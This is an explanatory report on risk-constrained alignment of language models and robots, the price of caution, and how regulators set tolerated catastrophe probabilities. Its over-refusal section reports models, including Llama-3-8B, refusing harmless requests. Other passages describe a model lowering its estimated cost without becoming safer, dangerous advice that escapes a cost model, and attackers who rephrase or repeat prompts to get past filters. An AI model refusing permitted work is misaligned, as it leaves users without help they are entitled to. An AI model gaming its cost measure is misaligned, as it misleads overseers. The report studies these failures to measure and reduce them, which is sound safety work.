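The practical version also drops the adjustable Lagrange multiplier, because noisy estimates of reward and cost make it unstable. Zhang and colleagues instead train the safety stage with a deliberately large, fixed multiplier, then average the resulting network weights with those of the helpful model, in a ratio the designer chooses. Their theorem about staying within a cost limit covers an idealised algorithm that enforces the limit at every update, not the practical version.

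The researchers trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The new method beat Safe RLHF overall on helpfulness and harmlessness, and its harmlessness scores varied less. The 83 harm-provoking prompts are too few to reveal much about rare harms.

A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and R-Judge, a benchmark that measures how well a model recognises unsafe interactions. The interactions have multiple turns, and some contain injected malicious instructions. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the model flags, specificity is the share of safe cases that it passes, and F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. SACPO is an earlier two-stage method without a risk measure.

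| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Stepwise alignment, entropic | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| Stepwise alignment, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a model that flagged every interaction as unsafe would have an F1 of 65% on this test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe interactions. The CVaR version still flagged about half of the safe interactions as unsafe. The test also measures how well a model recognises harm in a transcript, which is a different skill from avoiding harm in its own responses.

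### One model with an adjustable tail

Earlier risk-averse fine-tuning required a separate model for each tail size α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can change α after training. A small network converts α into adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to the parameter count. Another network predicts where the tail begins for each prompt and each α, and this prediction is used as ν in the variational formula.

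The method maximises the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. In the safety task, reward is the negative of the learned cost, so there is no budget and no separate measure of helpfulness. The objective also averages over prompts, so safety compensation can still occur between them, with very good results on some prompts offsetting a dangerous tail on others.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. The table gives the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses, and lower costs are safer. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the values in between.

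| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| Starting model, with α stated in the prompt | −0.98 | −1.17 | −1.46 | −1.63 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 only | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| Trained for α = 0.1 only | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| Separate model for each α | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |

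The single model nearly matches the separate ones, but so does the model trained only for α = 0.1, which suggests the adjustable setting adds little on this task. A designer who cares only about harm could train for the smallest tail. Adjustment should matter more where caution makes answers less useful, an effect the safety task did not measure.

Liu and colleagues also had a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of the responses. It never rated the starting model safer than the risk-conditioned one. It rated the separately trained models safer by a small margin, in 52% to 56% of comparisons, which agrees with the cost model's ranking.

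### Calibrating machine scores to human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and filter its responses. A machine scores each response for harm, and the method chooses the cut-off so that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays within a target:

1. For each of a sample of prompts, generate several candidate responses and have people rate the harm in each.
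2. For every possible cut-off, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no candidate remains, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.
3. Compute the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which this upper bound stays within the target, provided that it also does so at every lower cut-off.

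When in use, the system generates responses to a prompt until one scores below the cut-off. If half the responses qualify, this takes two attempts on average, and if one in 20 qualifies, it takes 20. A machine score that matches human judgement poorly makes the cut-off stricter and the system slower, but the guarantee still holds. The bound is conservative for any single answer because the calibration uses the worst of the accepted candidates.

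Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, using 60% of them for calibration. They allowed a 5% error probability and tried tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. The average CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within the target in every setting. The number of attempts fell as the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones.

The "human" ratings, however, came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from versions of Detoxify the researchers had retrained on biased data. The experiment therefore shows that the calibration can correct one classifier to match another. Repeating it with people could take up to 192,000 ratings, since each of the 6,000 calibration prompts had up to 32 candidates. The main version's guarantee is also exact only in the limit of a large sample. Chen and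 colleagues describe two alternatives that are valid at any sample size but more cautious, and therefore slower.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also keeps the original model's weights fixed and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

### Modelled harm and actual harm

HC-RLHF tests a model on fresh prompts but scores the responses with the cost model that guided training. Using fresh prompts protects against an unlucky sample of prompts but not against errors in the cost model, because the same errors recur on the new prompts.

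Suppose a language model learns to give confident but dangerous medical advice in 30% of its responses, and the cost model does not detect the danger. The cost model gives every response a cost of about −8, although the true cost of the dangerous ones is 20. The estimated mean is −8, with almost no variation, so the language model easily passes. The true mean is 0.7 × (−8) + 0.3 × 20 = 0.4, which exceeds a budget of zero. Testing on more prompts would only make the designer more certain of the wrong figure. RAD and risk-conditioned fine-tuning have the same weakness.

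To close this gap, people would have to rate responses from the finished model, and the designer would have to run the test on those ratings. Conformal tail risk control works this way, which is its main advantage over the other methods. But it needs many ratings when harms are rare. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 10,000 is harmful takes about 30,000 rated responses with no harmful ones among them. The raters must also be able to recognise the harm.

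The experiments instead used other language models as judges. These were trained separately from the cost model, but an AI judge can still share its blind spots, for instance by mistaking a polite tone for safety. The judges' ratings mostly confirmed that the new methods reduced harm compared with the starting model, but gave weaker support for the improvements over Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to lower its estimated costs without becoming safer, and they recommend human evaluation of the worst responses.

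Every guarantee in this section also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and to 50% of prompts that use a certain trick. If one prompt in 1,000 uses the trick, the overall rate is 0.15%. If the trick spreads to a tenth of prompts, the rate rises to 5.1%, although the model has not changed. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that attackers may rephrase requests to evade detection, and leaves the problem to future work. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data, which requires knowing how the prompts have changed.

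An attacker can also repeat a prompt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Against a determined attacker, the relevant risk is therefore that of the worst prompt over many attempts, and none of these methods bounds it. The HarmBench results show that some versions of RAD resist unfamiliar attacks somewhat better than Safe RLHF, but they compare one model's answers with another's and do not measure how often either model gave a harmful answer.

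The experiments on these methods used models with 70 million to eight billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods work on much larger ones. A more capable model might follow the intended limit more accurately, but it might also be better at finding responses whose cost a fixed cost model underestimates. Separating these effects would require training models of several sizes against the same cost model, then having people rate their responses.

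## What caution costs in performance

A limit on cost usually lowers reward, and a cautious version of the limit lowers it further. In the earlier example, a careful route has reward 10 and cost 0, and a shortcut has reward 20 and cost 100. Without a limit, the best policy always takes the shortcut and earns 20. Under a budget of 25 on expected cost, it takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 12.5. No algorithm that meets the limit can avoid this loss of 7.5. If the designer trains with a budget of 10 to be safe, the policy takes the shortcut a tenth of the time and earns 11. The further loss of 1.5 comes from conservatism. In general, the loss from conservatism is the reward of the best policy that meets the actual limit, minus the reward of the policy chosen under a stricter or more pessimistic version.

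### How safety margins stack

Suppose a delivery robot's cost per shift is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3, and each extra point of mean cost allows five more deliveries. The true requirement is that at most 5% of shifts cost more than 25. The designer then adds four safeguards, one after another:

| Safeguard added | Highest mean cost allowed | Deliveries | Actual chance of a violation |
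|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0.05) | 20.1 | 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Lower δ to 0.01 | 18.0 | 90 | 1 in 100 |
| Limit CVaR at α = 0.01 instead | 17.0 | 85 | 1 in 260 |
| Use a 95% upper confidence bound on the mean | 13.7 | 68 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Cut the internal budget to 20 | 8.7 | 43 | 1 in 35 million |

The third row uses the normal-distribution formula from *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), which puts this CVaR 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth assumes that the designer's estimate of the mean has a standard error of 2 but is correct. Each safeguard is defensible by itself, but together they reduce deliveries by more than half. Even if the estimate were 3.3 points too low, the final policy would violate its budget in only about one shift in 140,000.

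The loss in performance also depends on the tail of the distribution. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, studied how much supply a distribution network needs to meet random demand. By their scaling rules, halving δ from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes about 10% more capacity if the tail of demand shrinks exponentially, and 26% more if the probability of demand above x shrinks like 1/x³. In their simulations, replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR limit required about 1.12 times the optimal quantities with a light tail and 1.93 times with a heavy one. Scaling the plan back until it only just met the chance constraint removed most of the excess. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) also describes CVaR substitutes as often too conservative in practice.

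Pessimism about the distribution can be far more expensive. Deo and Murthy planned for the worst distribution within 0.1 of the best guess in KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. At 95% reliability, this raised expense by 33% with light tails and 235% with heavy ones. At 99.2%, the increases were 120% and 9,067%. To guarantee a violation probability of 0.8% for every distribution in that range, the design must have a violation probability of about one in 90 million under the best guess. When the designer knew how each demand varied but not how the demands moved together, the extra expense stayed within a constant factor.

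Combining safety margins does not always increase safety. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* warns that two approximations can each be conservative alone but not when combined.

### Safe tails in locomotion but not in navigation

The delivery example assumes that training finds the best policy the stricter limit allows, but real training can find a much worse one. Tetteh and Fleming examined whether policies could bring the average cost of their worst tenth of episodes (CVaR at α = 0.1) within a budget of 25 and still do their task. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes with the policy's own randomness switched off.

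The first experiments used five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, on three tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. SAC, TRPO and PPO each used a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS constrained each policy update.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
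| PointGoal1 | PPO | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO kept its mean cost within 25, and it earned little reward.

Tetteh and Fleming then made 38 training runs with four stricter families of constraint, 29 of them on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

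- Feasibility gating (13 runs) pursues reward only in states from which a critic predicts no violation.
- Budget as state (4 runs) shows the policy how much budget remains and replaces reward with a penalty once it is spent.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) adjusts the price of cost using the tail of the ten latest episodes.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) penalises the predicted tail of each action's future cost.

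As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

Those PointGoal1 policies were worse than doing nothing. *SafeDreamer* (2023) points out that robots in these tasks start clear of obstacles, so a robot that stays put is trivially safe. It would earn about the same return as those policies, with a CVaR of zero. The tail limit on PointGoal1 can therefore be met, but training did not find even this solution.

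The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where a robot runs under a speed limit. The next table includes OQ-SAC, a version of ORAC with a fixed multiplier for each task. Most entries are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Return, OQ-SAC | CVaR, OQ-SAC | Return, SAC | CVaR, SAC | Return, PPO | CVaR, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
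| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC kept CVaR within budget in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. SAC with a multiplier did so in every run on Ant and Walker2d. No method kept CVaR within budget on any navigation task.

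OQ-SAC did not need its tail estimate or its optimistic exploration to succeed in locomotion. With either one removed, it remained safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose to 1,246 without the tail estimate and 1,162 without the exploration. In single runs, SAC with a multiplier also had a safe tail when trained with a lower internal budget, with a return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah at a budget of 10 and 1,000 on Hopper at a budget of 5. WCSAC was safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 2,756. It was also safe on Ant, but its return there was −683.

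Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. One OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah, and another did so in 99.5% of test episodes on Walker2d. Both had a median return of over 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

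This explanation nearly restates the result. If the CVaR at α = 0.1 is within budget, then at least 90% of episodes are too, so any policy with a safe tail and a high return must produce safe, rewarding episodes most of the time. The pattern describes the policies that training produced and does not rule out better ones. Tetteh and Fleming call it an association that is neither necessary nor sufficient for tail control.

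They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then to 177. With 16, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The run with two hazards was an exception, with a return of −0.4 and a CVaR of 116. A robot should be able to drive around a single hazard, so the excess cost in that setting probably reflects the training method, which used the same small multiplier throughout.

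The study has other considerable limitations. All 38 runs with stricter constraints used one random seed per configuration, and only 17 measurements on PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, followed the standard test. Each CVaR estimate is based on ten episodes. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so the study cannot separate the effect of hazard layout from other differences between the two kinds of task.

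### An impossible limit or a poor algorithm

Other results suggest that navigation with a safe tail is possible. SafeDreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes, matched the reward of an unconstrained algorithm on PointGoal1 with a mean cost close to zero. The CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean, so it was below 25 if the mean was below 2.5. SafeDreamer used images from front and rear cameras, so its robot had different information from Tetteh and Fleming's.

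*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies the use of a filter that overrides dangerous actions. When the filter checked actions by simulating their consequences, the system had no violations on a goal-reaching task and a circling task, and its reward was at least as high as that of CPO and unconstrained SAC.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, identify one way an algorithm can be needlessly cautious. Suppose a robot must enter a room to earn reward, and one of its two actions there is dangerous. While the policy still sometimes takes the dangerous action, entering the room raises the expected cost. CPO with a budget of zero therefore never makes entry more likely, even though the robot could learn to behave safely inside. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments,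 and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

On a task where a car drives in circles, SB-TRPO and CPO both had no violations in 99% of episodes. Average reward, counting unsafe episodes as zero, was 7.5 for SB-TRPO and 0.96 for CPO. Since the two were equally safe, CPO's lower reward was clearly due to the algorithm. The comparison is less clear on a harder goal task, where SB-TRPO earned 1.6 with 68% of episodes safe and CPO earned −1.3 with 86% safe. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports a method that had no violations and reached the goal more often than two competitors, both of which had violations.

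Some limits are impossible to meet. If gusts bring down a drone in 3% of flights whatever it does, no policy can satisfy δ = 0.01. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) notes that safety constraints can also become infeasible when combined with other design requirements.

A Lagrange multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning that a problem may be infeasible, but it isn't proof, because poor training can produce the same growth. Paternain and colleagues show that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a separate multiplier for each state to find the states where no policy can be safe. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, the multiplier on an unmet constraint grew until learning collapsed, and after the researchers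 normalised the multipliers, the agent could meet each requirement separately and still do its task. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an emergency-braking example in which a policy trained for 50 steps ran into unavoidable violations, while training for 10,000 steps essentially solved the problem.

Three checks give firmer answers:

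1. Train for low cost alone, ignoring reward, and test simple policies such as standing still. One policy that meets the limit proves that the limit is feasible.
2. Look for a policy that meets the limit and also performs well, using another algorithm, more training, extra sensors or a human operator. Success shows that the original algorithm lost reward unnecessarily, or lacked information it needed.
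3. Calculate an upper bound on reward. For any fixed λ ≥ 0, no policy within the expected-cost limit can earn more than the maximum of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) over all policies.

In the shortcut example, λ = 0.1 gives 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 for the careful route and 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 for the shortcut, so no policy within budget can earn more than 12.5. In a large task, the bound is valid only if the designer can find the true maximum or an upper bound on it. A neural network's best attempt may fall below the maximum, so failing to find a good safe policy does not prove that none exists.

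### Caution that more data can remove

In the delivery example, the confidence bound lowers the allowed mean cost by 3.3 points, which means about 16 fewer deliveries. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and recover about eight of them. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018), on engineering design, describes a margin of this kind that disappears with perfect information. The other three safeguards would still reduce performance as much as before, because they do not depend on how much the designer knows. The conflict between the careful route and the shortcut would also remain.

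With good estimates, the avoidable loss of reward can be small. SOOPER lost little reward when its designers made it more pessimistic. Wendl and colleagues describe its performance in simulation as near-optimal, with no violations during learning. By contrast, on the offline benchmark DSRL, CPQ lost most of its reward and still exceeded the budget on more than half of the tasks.

Too little data can also make caution seem to reduce performance less than it does. When Deo and Murthy planned from 1,000 samples of light-tailed demand and aimed for 99.9% reliability, the plans achieved only 96.8%. The plans cost less because they missed the target. If a policy appears to have a negative price of conservatism, it must be breaking the limit, because it has earned more than any compliant policy could.

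### Inaction and "no solution found"

An agent can often satisfy a constraint by doing nothing. In *Direct Behavior Specification*, an agent that had to meet all its requirements at once learned to meet them but failed its main task entirely. It could not improve at the task without breaking a constraint along the way, so training stalled. The researchers got their best results by making success at the task a constraint too, which pushed the agent away from the safe but useless policy.

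An algorithm also loses reward when it returns "no solution found", because the system then uses its fallback. In the earlier example with ten policies, one with a true cost of 22 passed the strict test only 14% of the time. If that policy earns 100 and the fallback earns 60, the expected reward is 0.14 × 100 + 0.86 × 60 = 65.6, and the price of conservatism is 100 − 65.6 = 34.4. Again, more test data would recover much of the loss.

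### Refusing harmless requests

For a language model, the equivalent of inaction is refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to safety training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording in those requests as well as the harmful content.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models with publicly available weights, using other language models as judges. The table shows results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

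| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata refused two-fifths of harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both measures. Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debate about free speech and refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

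These models differ in much more than the strictness of their training, so the audit does not show what happens when one developer makes training stricter. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer by comparing differently trained versions of language-model agents with the models they started from. Versions that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the training method, too little data or a real conflict between the two goals.

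In the audit, Qwen had low rates of both errors, which suggests that much of the conflict is avoidable. Changes in training also suggest this. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model for exploring harmful lines of thought in its private reasoning and then giving a safe answer. This helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones and reduced over-refusal. Despite its stricter training target, HC-RLHF also produced more helpful answers than Safe RLHF.

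### Whether lost reward is the intended price

Supporters of strict limits reply that such limits are expected to reduce reward. The SafeDreamer paper ranks any policy that meets its constraint above any that does not, regardless of reward. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive budget misrepresents the problem when any violation is a catastrophe. When they raised the budget of the older algorithms from 0 to 15, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without gaining substantially more reward.

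An unsafe policy's higher reward is no evidence of excessive caution, because that policy was never an acceptable option. This justifies the reward lost to the limit itself, but not the reward lost to a poor algorithm or duplicated margins. The argument also depends on the cost function including the harm of doing nothing. A car that stops on a motorway endangers people, and a model that refuses an urgent medical question may leave someone worse off. If the cost function leaves out such harms, a stricter limit can increase total harm while the measured cost falls.

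Extra margins can be worthwhile as protection against errors in the cost model, but the designer should then say how large an error they are meant to cover. In the delivery example, the last safeguard reduced the chance of a violation from one in 12,000 to one in 35 million and resulted in 25 fewer deliveries, although the stated requirement was one in 20. If the designer would accept that trade even if the cost model were accurate, the stated δ was too high.

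## Choosing the tolerated probability of catastrophic and irreversible harm

Choosing the tolerated violation probability δ is a value judgement informed by evidence. Evidence can show how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost to prevent, but how much risk is acceptable depends on how people value lives, benefits and fairness to those who bear the danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that judgement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

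### Four ways to choose δ

One approach weighs expected harm against benefit. If a deployment is worth $100 million to society and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the benefit exceeds the expected harm if the probability of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. The best argument for this approach is that it applies one standard to every decision and counts the harm of doing nothing. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have severe AI risks priced in advance, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

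But the acceptable probability depends heavily on the cost of the worst case, which is usually the least certain figure. At $1 quadrillion, it falls to one in ten million. If expected harm is infinite, as it can be with very heavy tails, no positive probability is acceptable. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly objects that once extinction enters the calculation, almost any cost of preventing it looks tolerable, however weak the evidence that it is likely. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' estimates of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

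Weighing total harm against total benefit can justify endangering people who receive none of the benefit. A societal risk limit protects them by capping the risk that anyone may impose on others. Regulators often set the cap by comparing it with risks that people already face. The main objection is that a fixed cap does not account for the benefits of taking the risk. It could forbid a system that would cure many diseases while allowing one with trivial benefits that is only slightly safer.

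A third approach requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must adopt a practical safeguard even if the risk is already below the cap or can't be calculated precisely. However, the best practicable safeguards may still leave too much danger, especially with a new technology, so British regulators combine ALARP with a cap. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that defined three regions of risk. Risk is unacceptable in the highest region, tolerable in the middle one if it is ALARP, and broadly acceptable in the lowest.

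The last approach forbids an act however small its probability of causing disaster. Its supporters can argue that nothing would compensate for human extinction, and that a ban gives a company no calculation to adjust under commercial pressure. Taken literally, a ban on risking disaster forbids everything, because any act, and any refusal to act, carries some nonzero probability of disaster. A workable ban instead names a type of act, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. The system may still fail to recognise such a request, so the designer must still choose a tolerated probability δ for that failure.

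Science can sometimes rule out a disaster. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. No comparable calculation exists for most of the harms people fear from AI.

### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration gives its targets in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its own in a 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission states its goals relative to other risks.

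| Regulator | What the figure limits | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Each catastrophic failure condition, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Average probability per flight hour |
| FAA | Each hazardous failure condition, such as one that kills a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Average probability per flight hour |
| ONR | A worker's risk of death: unacceptable above | 10⁻³ | Per year |
| ONR | A member of the public's risk of death: unacceptable above | 10⁻⁴ | Per year |
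| ONR | Either person's risk of death: broadly acceptable below | 10⁻⁶ | Per year |
| ONR | Radiation accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people: unacceptable above | 10⁻⁵ | Per year |
| ONR | The same accidents: low regulatory priority below | 10⁻⁷ | Per year |
| NRC | A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% | Share of the risk from all other accidents |
| NRC | Nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from the plant | 0.1% | Share of the cancer risk from all other causes |

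The aviation figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore allowed a total rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for catastrophic system failures. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 such failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹.

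If all 100 conditions were exactly at this limit, an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would have a 0.03% annual risk of a catastrophic system failure. A fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have about three of these failures a year. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it does not accept a calculation alone as proof of safety. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. If experience suggests that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough.

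Meeting the nuclear figures is not enough to make a risk permissible either. ONR's framework guides inspectors but has no legal force, and the legal duty is to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The NRC's goals are set out in a policy statement, not a regulation.

### What AI developers and regulators have adopted

Koessler and colleagues distinguish AI risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. In their example of a risk threshold, the probability of criminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X or Y.

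One proposal is for companies to first choose risk thresholds, then work out which capabilities would push risk above them, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. This is because capabilities are easier to test than risk, and a strict risk threshold would give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. But a limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

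Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing a numerical risk limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies these thresholds as the most common way of deciding what risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework only implies one through its capability thresholds. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

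In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that some AI laws define critical risks or incidents by severity, using thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds determine which harms a company must consider, but not how probable those harms are allowed to be.

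OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice, also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It sorts models into capability tiers. In the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm and does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not specify what probability is acceptable. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having done so.

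Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, which leaves room for judgement about what counts as strong or significant. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument for safety. It must also explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, which is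 closer to weighing expected harm than to setting a fixed limit.

Competition is a reason for regulators to set δ. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competitive pressure grew.

### From a lifetime limit to a limit per use

A δ without a unit is meaningless. Suppose society accepts a probability L of catastrophe over a system's lifetime, and the system has N independent uses, each with probability p of causing one. The limit is then

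1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ L.

For small L, this gives p ≈ L/N. A lifetime limit of one in 10,000 over a billion uses therefore allows about 10⁻⁴/10⁹ = 10⁻¹³ per use, or one in ten trillion.

The number of uses can change after approval. If the system is used 100 billion times, with a 10⁻¹³ probability of catastrophe each time, the lifetime risk rises to about 1%, even though each use is as safe as before. The designer must then tighten the limit per use or cap the number of uses.

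### Copies that fail together

If a model is used N times and each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is at most Np by the union bound, even if the uses are not independent. But copies of one model have the same weights and can share a flaw, which affects how large a disaster could be, how much protection backups provide and how strong the evidence is.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If it does, each use fails with probability one in a million. Otherwise, no use fails. The average risk per use is one in 100 million. If failures were independent, a billion uses would produce about ten, and at least one would be almost certain. Here, there is instead a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1,000. The expected number is the same, but 1,000 failures in a short time could overwhelm hospitals or bring down a power grid when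 ten scattered ones would not.

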